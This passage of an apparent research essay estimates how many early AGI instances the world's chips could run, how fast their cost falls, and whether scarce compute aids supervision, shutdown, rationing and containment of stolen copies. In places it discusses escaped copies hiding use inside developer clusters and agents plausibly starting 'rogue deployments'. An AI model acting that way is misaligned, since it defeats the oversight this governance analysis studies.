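The project's estimates range from the equivalent of tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human professionals, with most methods near the upper end. It also gives averages, including one of 61 million that excludes the most extreme results, but these aren't very useful because they mix different years and treat incompatible assumptions as repeated measurements of the same thing. The range is more informative. At the low end, AGI would add as many professionals to the economy as a mid-sized city has, and at the high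 end it would add more workers than the United States has.

One reader objected to counting only the chips from one training run, because a company whose systems could do any remote job could outbid every other customer for cloud computing and use its revenue to rent more, until most of the world's chips were running AGIs. The same could happen if someone stole the weights or an AGI escaped. The project replied that owners have committed many chips under long contracts, that a government might keep the system on its own secure machines, and that nobody knows how quickly a developer could get more compute. These are reasons to expect a delay, perhaps of months, but the world's other chips are still relevant.

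### The chips in 2026

Two years after devrandom's estimate, 24,000 accelerators is a small number. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100 equivalents, based on each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Since the unit ignores memory, it is only a rough guide to how many instances a chip can run.

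Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so only about 12 to 16 million were probably running. The lower figure is the total sold by the middle of 2025. If that total then grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Li found, it reached about 31 million by the middle of 2026. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper report by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch AI for a figure of about 20 million "AI chips", but this is probably also a count of H100 equivalents, not physical chips.

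No single developer can use the whole stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of about 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The total is about 6 million, but the estimates have wide margins of error, especially those for Google and Meta. The rest of the world's chips do other work, such as choosing what people see on social media or running smaller companies' models.

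OpenAI's share alone is more than 70 times the size of the cluster in devrandom's estimate. In 2025 it used about half of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. In 2024 most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a calculation that counts only the chips from the final training run misses most of the compute a developer could switch to a new system.

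The chips are already in use, however. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. To run a million instances of a new system, a developer has to take chips from paying customers or from its own research. It would have good reason to do so if the new system were much more valuable than the old ones, but it might not switch all the chips over immediately.

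### Agents and workers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 agents at once. If each agent did the work of one engineer, that would be equivalent to adding about 30,000 engineers to the company.

But an agent is a unit of software, and agents vary widely in how much work they do. An agent may spend most of its time waiting for a test to finish or a person to answer a question. Several agents may share a job that one person would do alone, with one writing a program and the others checking it. Some of their work will be useless, and somebody has to find out which part. On the other hand, agents can work through the night and write far faster than any person.

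The amount of work that a given number of agents can do depends heavily on their speed, how much of the time they are busy, and how often their results are usable. In a hypothetical case, 30,000 agents work at human speed, are busy a quarter of the time, and produce usable results in one case out of ten. They do as much as 750 people who are always busy. If they are instead always busy, work five times as fast as a person for 24 hours a day instead of eight, and produce usable results half the time, they do as much as 225,000 people.

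Counting workers by their output of words is the opposite mistake, and just as easy to make. *Counting AGIs* estimates that ChatGPT was producing about 9 million tokens per second in 2024. That equals the output of 675,000 people at Davidson's rate of 13.33 tokens per second, or nearly 8 million at typing speed. But ChatGPT could not replace that many workers, because GPT-4 could do only a small part of most jobs.

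The count also doesn't show how many agents the hardware could run. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100 equivalents, or about 40 for each of the 30,000 agents, but most of those chips were presumably serving customers or training new models. The count is more useful for thinking about supervision, because 30,000 agents are already too many for a few people to watch one by one.

### The estimate with current hardware

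The 2024 calculation can be redone with these figures. In the low-compute case, a near-AGI system needs no more hardware than Llama 3 did in devrandom's estimate, so one H100 equivalent can run 50 instances. In the high-compute case, the system is as large as the one in the memory objection, and each instance needs about 10 H100 equivalents. The last column adds inference scaling to the high-compute case, assuming that each instance makes 100 attempts in parallel at every step and keeps the best.

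| Hardware | H100 equivalents | Cheap | Expensive | Expensive, 100 attempts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large data centre (Colossus 1, in Memphis) | 300,000 | 15 million | 30,000 | 300 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 87 million | 174,000 | 1,740 |
| World, running at the end of 2025 (higher estimate) | 16 million | 800 million | 1.6 million | 16,000 |
| World, sold by mid-2026 | 31 million | 1.6 billion | 3.1 million | 31,000 |

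The column that assumes each instance needs little computing power is too high for long tasks. If each instance's working memory filled a whole H100, OpenAI's fleet could run fewer than 2 million instances instead of 87 million. Every figure also assumes that the owner stops all other work. Keeping half of the chips for customers and research would halve the numbers, but this is a small change compared with the differences between columns, which are factors of 100 or more.

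The stock has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, so a system that arrives later would start with more hardware than any row in the table reflects.

Estimates based on the brain are even more uncertain. The 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025 can do a peak of about 3 × 10²² operations per second. *Counting AGIs* uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain, which means these chips could run about 32 million human-level systems. The reader who questioned the project's numerator prefers 10¹⁴, which gives 320 million. But some forecasters put the brain as high as 10²¹, and then all the chips in the world could run only about 32. If AI needed that much compute, the first premise would be true in the strictest sense. Current models are evidence against this, because they already do a good deal of skilled work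 on a tiny fraction of that compute. But they may work differently from a brain, and the work they still can't do may need much more compute.

The best argument for the first premise is that AGI may arrive before it can run efficiently. Davidson, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expects that developers will first be able to do every task only by using a huge amount of compute for each run, and later with less. The first AGI workforce would then be smaller than the human one. Developers in a race have a reason to build such a system as soon as they can run it, without waiting for an efficient version. If so, the right-hand column best describes the first day, and the low-compute column describes a later stage.

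Even then, "a few" would usually mean thousands. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would run fewer than 100 instances only if each occupied more than 17,000 H100 equivalents, which is most of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3. If it ran only one or two, as in the thought experiment about 1999, each would need close to a million. A defender of early deployment can still say that 1,740 instances are far easier to oversee than 87 million, but would then be accepting thousands of systems at work from the start, and assuming that each needs roughly a hundred times the hardware of a brain-sized model that makes a single attempt.

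## What one running instance costs, and how long it stays expensive

The second premise is that each instance stays expensive, compared with the human labour it replaces, for long enough to matter. The cost of an instance depends on how many accelerators it occupies:

**cost per hour = accelerators per instance × price of one accelerator-hour**

This example assumes that an accelerator costs $2 an hour and a skilled worker costs $50 an hour. If 50 instances share an accelerator, each costs 4 cents an hour. A brain-sized model that needs 10 accelerators costs $20 an hour, less than the worker. If that model makes 100 attempts in parallel at every step, it needs 1,000 accelerators and costs $2,000 an hour, 40 times as much as the worker.

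Only the $2,000 system starts with a period of scarcity. The other two cost less than the worker from the first day. The second premise therefore holds only if the first near-AGI systems use a great deal of compute every time they run and their price falls slowly.

### Why the first systems may cost more than people

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the main argument that the first systems will be expensive in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). In late 2024, employees of leading AI companies told reporters that pre-training much larger models was bringing only modest gains. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Shortly before those reports, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and showed that its scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more compute on each question. Ord asked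 what would change if most further progress came from this kind of inference scaling.

Earlier research suggested that ten times as much compute at each use often improves a model about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference**

Ten times as much pre-training compute makes each use of the model only about three times as expensive, because developers usually put part of the increase into training on more data rather than into a larger model. By Ord's rule, getting the same gain from inference alone takes about 27 times as much compute per use.

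Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many, so a million copies become 10,000. Ord considers the number of copies important for governance because it affects how much the world changes on the day a new model is ready.

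Each extra factor of ten in inference can also make a system up to ten times more expensive to use. On the earlier trends, Ord would have expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour, so that their profits could pay for more and more copies. With more inference, there might instead be an initial period in which human-level AI exists but costs more than the people it could replace. Safety researchers could then study it, and developers could show it to the world's leaders, before it transformed society.

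A developer could afford the huge runs that Davidson expects the first AGI to need, as long as there were only a few. In Ord's rough figures, a model of GPT-4's level trains on about 10 trillion tokens and uses about 1,000 to answer a question. If the developer asked it only one question, the answer could run to trillions of tokens before it noticeably increased the total compute used. The first near-AGI system might therefore be an ordinary-looking model that somebody runs at enormous expense on a few chosen tasks. The case for early deployment depends on this situation, though Ord was not arguing for early deployment himself.

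Something like this has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). However, Ord warns that many methods of inference scaling stop helping after a certain point. A developer that gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it, so it can't count on reaching AGI by spending more to run the model it already has.

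### When the extra compute goes into training

Ord also considered a case in which developers use the expensive inference to train the next model instead of selling it to customers. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind built in 2017. It improved by repeating a cycle:

1. A model looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program calls the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The model and the search together play better than the model does alone.
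3. The developers train a new version of the model to predict the moves that the search would choose. This step is called distillation.
4. The new model makes the search stronger, and the cycle starts again.

Within three days the program could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

If language models can improve in the same way, the developer pays for the extra inference once, during training, and every later user benefits. Instances of a near-AGI system could then be cheap from the start, with no period of scarcity. Ord also thought AGI might come sooner, and he expected outsiders to know less about such a system because a company could make its models much more capable without releasing anything. He was unsure whether the method would work for language models. It might stop producing gains early or need a much larger model at each step.

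The results in Go suggest that both cases could occur together. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero with search had an estimated rating of 5,185, far above any human. Without search, the model reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Distillation had made professional-level play possible without search, but the best play still needed thousands of calls to the model for every move. If AI in general follows this pattern, the strongest system will always be expensive to run, while a system as strong as last year's best will cost much less.

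### What happens to the price of a fixed capability

In a later essay, Ord argued that inference costs would be a lasting burden. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, helps largely by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but each long output adds a new cost.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that such costs can be high at first but probably won't stay high. Suppose a certain complex piece of software costs $50,000 to build with the first AI capable of it. If the fastest plausible trend continues, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

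The article also gives a real example, the cost of solving roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to do this in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

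Developers contribute to such falls by distilling large models into smaller ones, training models to reason more briefly and finding ways to produce each token with less computation. Chip makers contribute by selling more computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates the overall fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

This suggests that the initial period of high prices could be short, but it doesn't refute Ord's 2025 argument, which needs only that there be such a period. Epoch AI also gives some reasons for caution. Below a certain size, a model may be too small for difficult work, however well its developers train it. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and they tend to do better on benchmarks (standard tests) than elsewhere, so benchmark prices may exaggerate how fast useful work gets cheaper. That matters because an employer replacing an engineer needs the system to cope with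 whatever comes up.

### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the yearly fall in price range from less than twofold to 900-fold, mostly because they measure different things.

The highest figures come from Epoch AI, which found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That earlier analysis tracked the price per token, but a reasoning model may cost less per token and still cost more per answer because it uses many more tokens. Epoch AI now considers the analysis weak evidence for that reason, and because some models may have done well on the benchmarks only by training on similar questions.

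Gundlach and colleagues instead multiplied the price of each token by the number of tokens a model needed to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price, but the rate depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

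Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can continue because last year's best score gets cheaper to reach, while developers use larger models and longer reasoning to reach this year's. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending on inference. A near-AGI system would be among the most expensive models to run when it first appeared, and the cost of running it would then start to fall.

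They also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms. To reduce the effect of profit margins, they looked at models whose weights anyone can download, since many companies compete to run them. They then removed the effect of falling chip prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22 for this factor, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and explains why raw prices can fall much faster. Developers can spend extra compute on training to make a model cheaper to run, for instance by training a small model on far more data than usual. Cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If training budgets stopped growing, this part of the price decline would probably slow down.

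*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate of how fast prices are falling. It matched 21,024 posted prices with a capability measure derived from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token for a given capability fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so almost all of the fall happened when new models came out. Two months in 2025 accounted for half of it, and there was no measurable fall between January and July 2026.

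Zhu's figure is low partly because it covers the whole market and counts every listed model equally, while the other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a certain score. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell about 7-fold a year when every model counted equally and about 20-fold when the most heavily used models counted for more. But these models all come from one online marketplace, so they may not represent the whole market.

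Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task had fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI gave the same figure for AI in general in September 2026.

An employer will look for the cheapest system that can do a job well enough, and will care about the price of the finished work. The estimates of a 5- to 13-fold fall in price a year are therefore the most relevant to the second premise. Zhu's results show that the fall can stop for months at a time. A chip shortage could cause a longer pause, since Sevilla expects it to raise the price of the best models for those willing to pay, while ordinary users move to smaller ones. Even so, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg,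 2026) reported in September that tokens were getting cheaper.

### How long scarcity lasts

If an instance costs C₀ per hour on the first day and its price falls by a factor of r every year, it costs C₀ / rᵗ after t years. The period of scarcity ends when this equals the hourly cost of a worker, w:

**length of the period of scarcity, in years = ln(C₀ / w) / ln(r)**

In the illustrative case, C₀ is $2,000 and w is $50, so the price has to fall by a factor of 40. The table also shows systems that start at $200 and $20,000.

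| Yearly fall in price | Starting at $200 an hour | Starting at $2,000 | Starting at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67-fold (Zhu, list price per token) | 2.7 years | 7.2 years | 11.7 years |
| 3-fold (better algorithms alone) | 1.3 years | 3.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 5-fold | 0.9 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 10-fold | 0.6 years | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 13-fold (Emberson and Roodman) | 0.5 years | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
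| 50-fold (close to OpenAI's estimate of 40) | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |

How long a system stays scarce depends much more on how fast its price falls than on its starting price. If prices fall tenfold a year, a system that starts out ten times more expensive stays scarce for only one more year. A $2,000 system would stay scarce for seven years if its price fell 1.67-fold a year, but for nineteen months if it fell tenfold a year.

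The expensive period also ends at different times for different jobs, since AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Even if a system could do every job equally well, the best-paid people would lose their price advantage first. If a system costs $2,000 an hour and its price falls tenfold each year, it becomes as cheap as a $500-an-hour specialist after about seven months, but takes two years to match a $20-an-hour worker. AI researchers are among the best-paid workers, so their employers would be among the first with a reason to buy many instances.

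Hourly rates are only a fair comparison if an instance and a person get the same amount done in an hour. Suppose the $2,000 instance works five times as fast as a person but only half of its results are usable. An hour's worth of usable human work then costs $800, and if costs fall tenfold a year, the period of scarcity lasts about fourteen months instead of nineteen. Checking the results adds to the cost. If a person who costs $50 an hour needs fifteen minutes to check each hour's worth of work, that adds $12.50, which cheaper chips don't reduce.

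### What an agent costs in 2026

By a rough estimate, a current frontier agent costs between $1.50 and $8 an hour to run, far less than a skilled worker in a rich country. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million such agents at once. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 130 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, or between 0.8 and 4 per agent. The hourly cost assumes a price of $2 per H100-hour.

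Customers may pay more than this because the estimate leaves out profit margins, research and idle chips. More importantly, agents can't yet replace most of the workers in this comparison. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports testing six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

So how long scarcity lasts depends on what it takes to close the gap between today's agents and a near-AGI system. If better training closes it and an agent still costs less than $8 an hour, the first near-AGI system will be cheaper than people from the start, and the second premise is false. Scarcity will occur only if a near-AGI agent needs at least 6 to 33 times as much compute as one of today's agents.

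Ord's hundredfold increase would raise an agent's cost to roughly $150 to $800 an hour, above that of the $50 worker. If the cost then fell tenfold a year, the agent would become as cheap as the worker in six to fourteen months. With a fivefold yearly fall, it would take eight to twenty-one months. These ranges depend on a rough estimate of the hourly cost, but they suggest that a defender of early deployment should expect about a year of scarcity rather than a decade.

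### How many instances run in the meantime

While the price falls, the number of instances that the hardware can run grows:

**instances after t years = N₀ × (hardware growth × efficiency growth)ᵗ**

N₀ is the number of instances on the first day, hardware growth is the yearly factor by which the stock of chips grows, and efficiency growth is the yearly factor by which the compute needed per instance falls. For efficiency growth, the factor of three for better algorithms is more appropriate than price estimates, because cheaper chips and lower profit margins reduce the price of an instance without reducing the compute it needs.

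Suppose a near-AGI system that needs 1,000 accelerators per instance had arrived in mid-2026, when all the world's AI chips together could have run about 31,000 instances. If hardware then grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, the number of instances grows 7.8-fold a year, or doubles about every four months. In the table, the price falls fivefold a year, partly because compute itself gets cheaper:

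| Time since the first system | Cost of one instance per hour | Instances the world's chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $2,000 | 31,000 |
| 1 year | $400 | 240,000 |
| 2 years | $80 | 1.9 million |
| 2.3 years | $50 | 3.4 million |
| 3 years | $16 | 15 million |

By the time an instance costs no more than a worker, the hardware can run more than three million instances. The number of instances it can run can therefore grow a hundredfold during a period of scarcity that looks comfortably long when judged by price, and anyone who hopes to supervise them has to keep up.

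The actual number would probably be much lower at first. Running 31,000 instances continuously at $2,000 an hour would cost more than $540 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 2,300 instances at $2,000 an hour, or about 91,000 at $50, if Anthropic used its compute for nothing else. On the first day, price would therefore limit the number of instances more than hardware would, and this limit would loosen as the price fell.

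The growth factor could also plausibly be higher than 7.8. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's own computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If efficiency grew threefold a year, the number of instances OpenAI could run would grow 12-fold a year, and faster still if the instances helped to improve their own efficiency.

### Who buys an instance at $2,000 an hour

A high price keeps out people with little money, including some who would do harm. Ord points out that stolen weights are less useful if the thief still has to pay for enormous amounts of inference, and that a model whose weights anyone can download is less dangerous for the same reason. Running one copy for a week would cost $336,000, which a lone criminal could hardly afford.

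A well-funded criminal group or a government could afford to run an instance at $2,000 an hour. If a gang expects to extort $10 million from a large company, it can spend 5,000 instance-hours on the attack before it makes a loss. A safety researcher with a $200,000 grant can buy only 100 hours. The researcher's work might be worth far more to the world, but most of the benefit would go to people who don't pay for it, so it doesn't add to the researcher's budget. A high price limits instances to the richest buyers and the most profitable uses, and there is no reason to expect these to be the safest.

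According to Ord, inference scaling helps most when a program or a person can check the answer objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming, and when the task would take a person a long time. Finding a way into a computer system fits that description, and so does much of AI research. AI companies already use their own systems heavily for this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

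A rich user can also get stronger results than others from the same model. When Ord wrote, OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. By Ord's rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, could perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷ if it had 10,000 times as much compute at each use. Regulators who look only at training compute would miss such a model, and most of the public would know only the cheaper, weaker version.

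Ord hopes that safety researchers will study the first human-level systems while they are still expensive. That will therefore happen only if access doesn't simply go to the highest bidder. A developer that reserves 100 instances for safety research gives up the $200,000 an hour that other customers would have paid.

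## Whether scarce compute gives control

The third premise is that people can control a few expensive instances more easily than many cheap ones. "Control" can mean at least four things. The developer may have few instances to supervise. The instances may run at known sites that somebody can switch off. The owners of the hardware or the model may be able to ration who uses the system. A stolen or escaped copy may have little hardware to run on.

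The price at which scarce compute stops helping with control depends on how many accelerators each instance needs. At $2 per accelerator-hour, an instance that needs 1,000 accelerators costs $2,000 an hour, while one that fits on an eight-accelerator server costs $16.

### Few instances to supervise

The developer has this kind of control because it can read what the instances on its own systems write and check what they do. A supervisor who earns $50 an hour and watches a single instance adds 2.5 per cent to its cost if the instance costs $2,000 an hour, doubles the cost at $50 an hour, and quadruples it at $16. One-to-one supervision is therefore cheap when an instance costs thousands of dollars an hour, but already a burden at a few hundred. By the end of the period of scarcity, a developer who insists on it pays twice as much as a competitor who doesn't.

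Watching instances around the clock also takes many people. Each instance needs 4.2 supervisors, because a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could have run 1,740 instances of the most compute-intensive system considered earlier. Those would need about 7,300 supervisors, which a large company could hire. The 87 million instances of the least compute-intensive system would need more supervisors than there are people in the United States.

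Inference scaling reduces the number of instances but not the amount of reasoning. If an instance makes 100 attempts in parallel, each at 40 tokens per second, it produces 4,000 tokens per second, of which its supervisor can read about five. The same hardware would produce as much text running 174,000 instances that made one attempt each. The supervisor can still check what the instance does, since only the chosen attempt leads to an action, but will miss almost all of the reasoning behind it.

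Other AI models can read the output that people don't, but they also need chips. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is putting significantly more compute into monitoring its models' written reasoning. At 2024 prices, reading a token cost a fifth to a third as much as writing one, so having a monitor as large as the system read everything it wrote once would add that fraction to the bill. A smaller monitor would cost less and probably miss more. While compute is scarce, running monitors also leaves fewer chips for paying customers who are waiting for them.

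### Known sites that can be switched off

The owner of a data centre can switch it off, and a state can order the owner to do so. This is one of the main ideas in compute governance, the use of rules about AI hardware to influence who builds and runs AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can find them. Owners can deny people access to them. Chips and operations can be counted. Finally, TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only ASML can supply.

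Sastry and colleagues were much less hopeful about finding every running copy of a model. One copy usually needs so little compute that regulators would struggle to identify the computers running it. This is one of their main reasons for regulating the development of powerful models as well as their use. Scarcity would remove much of this difficulty, because if every copy of a near-AGI system needed thousands of chips, running it would be about as conspicuous as training a model is now.

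Using scarce compute as a means of control still requires knowing where the chips are. In 2023 a US executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, but the government has since revoked it. Satellites can find big buildings that use a lot of power, but most large data centres contain ordinary computers, so the images may not show whether a building holds AI chips. A determined owner could also build underground, at a higher cost.

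The more serious problem is that developers can spread inference over many data centres, whereas training benefits from having all the chips in one. Ord (2025) makes this point in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He therefore expects data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers and export controls on chips to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI. Growth in inference reduces the number of copies, but it can also make them harder to find.

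Whether an expensive instance has a single off switch depends on why it is expensive. If its weights fill the memory of 1,000 accelerators, those accelerators need fast connections and will normally sit in one building. But if the instance makes 100 independent attempts on ten accelerators each, the attempts can run in 100 different buildings. They can also run one after another on the same ten accelerators, in which case a one-hour job takes about four days but the compute still costs $2,000.

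For a system with very large weights, the off switch works well when an instance costs several thousand dollars an hour to run. It is of little use once an instance costs a few dozen dollars an hour, because the instance then fits on a couple of servers. If a system is expensive only because it makes many attempts, there may be no single site to switch off, however much the system costs to run.

### Rationing who may use the system

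A developer decides who gets an account, a cloud company decides who can rent its chips, and a state can make rules for both. The most common proposal is to borrow "know your customer" rules from banking. Under the scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), cloud companies would have to verify the identity of anyone who uses more than a certain amount of compute, keep records of that use, and refuse large amounts to customers they have not verified. Regulators would inspect the records.

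The cloud company may not need to read its customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which the company only counts chip-hours and issues a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of the limit. But a customer can split an order among several cloud companies, and a firm with its own chips doesn't appear in anyone's records.

Counting operations works much better for large instances than for small ones. As Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, explains, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with a duty to declare those above 10²². Suppose a government applied the same two limits to running a model, and each accelerator did 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

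| Hardware for one instance | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 8 accelerators | 36 days | 10 years |

Real inference would take longer, because memory usually slows it down. To catch the single server within a reasonable time, the government would need to set a limit so low that it also covered many ordinary businesses.

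Current rules don't ration who may run a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the thresholds in European, American and British rules and found that all of them are based on training compute and impose no duties on inference. Ord mentions a partial exception, the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to take inference compute into account but doesn't restrict who may run a model. According to *The Inference Gap*, developers' own safety policies are also written on the assumption that a model's abilities are mostly fixed once training ends.

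Ansari then rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. However, they are ready only when the company cooperates and the users have low or medium capability. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. A government can therefore ration the use of a near-AGI system at home, but has much less control over what another government does with its own chips.

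In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest that cloud companies could check who a customer is, scan some requests for signs of misuse, and look for unusual jumps in compute use. They think these checks are most promising in combination. A suspicious request together with a jump in compute use might justify looking at the detailed logs, unless a verified customer has a legitimate reason for both. But privacy law and confidential contracts make monitoring difficult, especially when customers rent bare chips and run their own models on them. It's also unclear whether dangerous uses need enough compute to be noticeable.

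Scarcity helps with that last problem for a while. When one instance needs 1,000 accelerators, few customers can afford it, so a cloud company can ask each of them what they are doing. Once an instance needs only one or two servers, at $16 to $32 an hour, the order looks like any other. The developer can still refuse customers whatever an instance costs, as long as nobody else has the weights.

### Little hardware for a stolen or escaped copy

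Scarce compute gives control without anyone having to act, as long as few machines can run a copy of the system and their owners notice when someone misuses them. States can make this control last longer by restricting chip sales.

Ord observed in earlier work that weights that are very expensive to run are of little use to thieves who want a whole AI workforce. The GovAI report adds an exception for someone who wants only a few answers, for example about how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and can afford to spend a lot on each. Inference scaling may even increase this danger by bringing more models to the necessary level, including some that anyone can download. Goemans and colleagues describe a new inference method that brought Qwen3-4B, a downloadable model with only about 4 billion parameters, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

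Thieves can also wait, since stolen weights, unlike a stolen password, don't expire. If prices fell tenfold a year, the price of a $2,000 instance would match that of a $50 worker in about nineteen months. It would probably take longer for thieves, because part of the usual fall in price comes from new models, which they would not have. But Sastry and colleagues point out that people can often compress a large model or distil it into a smaller one that runs on less hardware.

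An escaped copy would need to use 1,000 accelerators without alerting their owner. If it rented them from a cloud company, somebody would have to pay $48,000 a day. Its use might be easier to hide inside its own developer's clusters, because 1,000 accelerators are about 0.06 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use their most capable models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge.

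Scarce compute limits thieves who want a large workforce until the cost of running an instance falls to about that of the workers it replaces, but someone who wants only a few very valuable or very harmful results can already afford $2,000 an hour.

### Whether one instance can be dangerous enough

A critic can accept all this and still think that the number of instances is a poor measure of the danger. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, MIRI argues that intelligence probably has threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual for the creatures that went through it, but too fast by evolutionary standards for other animals to adapt meaningfully. A single AI using a large part of the world's computing power might likewise be past a critical point. It could, for example, find designs that need far less hardware.

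Sastry and colleagues give other reasons why the harm from a model may be out of proportion to how much it is used. If a model designs a dangerous pathogen, people can share the design widely even if the model never runs again. Models that only the developer uses may be riskier than public ones if security is poor, because they may have easier access to private code and their own weights.

Defenders of early deployment reply that one slow instance can do less than a million fast ones, and people can watch it more closely. If it needs six months to work out a plan, its supervisors have that long to notice. Ord notes that systems that get their intelligence from inference scaling may turn out slower than humans, although Dario Amodei puts current systems at 10 to 100 times human speed.

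The comparison with chimpanzees also helps the defender in one respect. A single human with no tools or teachers isn't much of a threat to a group of chimpanzees. Humans became powerful because there were many of them and each generation built on what earlier ones had learned. A million copies of an AI that share their results resemble humanity more than one copy does. But the critic can answer that training gives even a single copy much of humanity's written knowledge.

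How much control scarce compute gives depends largely on the kind of harm. Defrauding millions of people or running a large company takes a lot of work, so a shortage of compute that allows only a few instances limits both. Designing a weapon may take only one good idea, which a few instances could produce. Close supervision can still prevent this, but only if the supervisors understand the system's work. Supervisors who can follow every step of a plan will often find the dangerous one, but if the system is far better at virology than they are, extra time to read its output may not help much.

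This makes the threshold objection stronger against superhuman systems than against near-AGI systems, which by definition still can't do some of the work of a skilled human. But a near-AGI system can still be far ahead of people in some fields, and the reply is weakest in those fields.

### What the owner of the hardware knows

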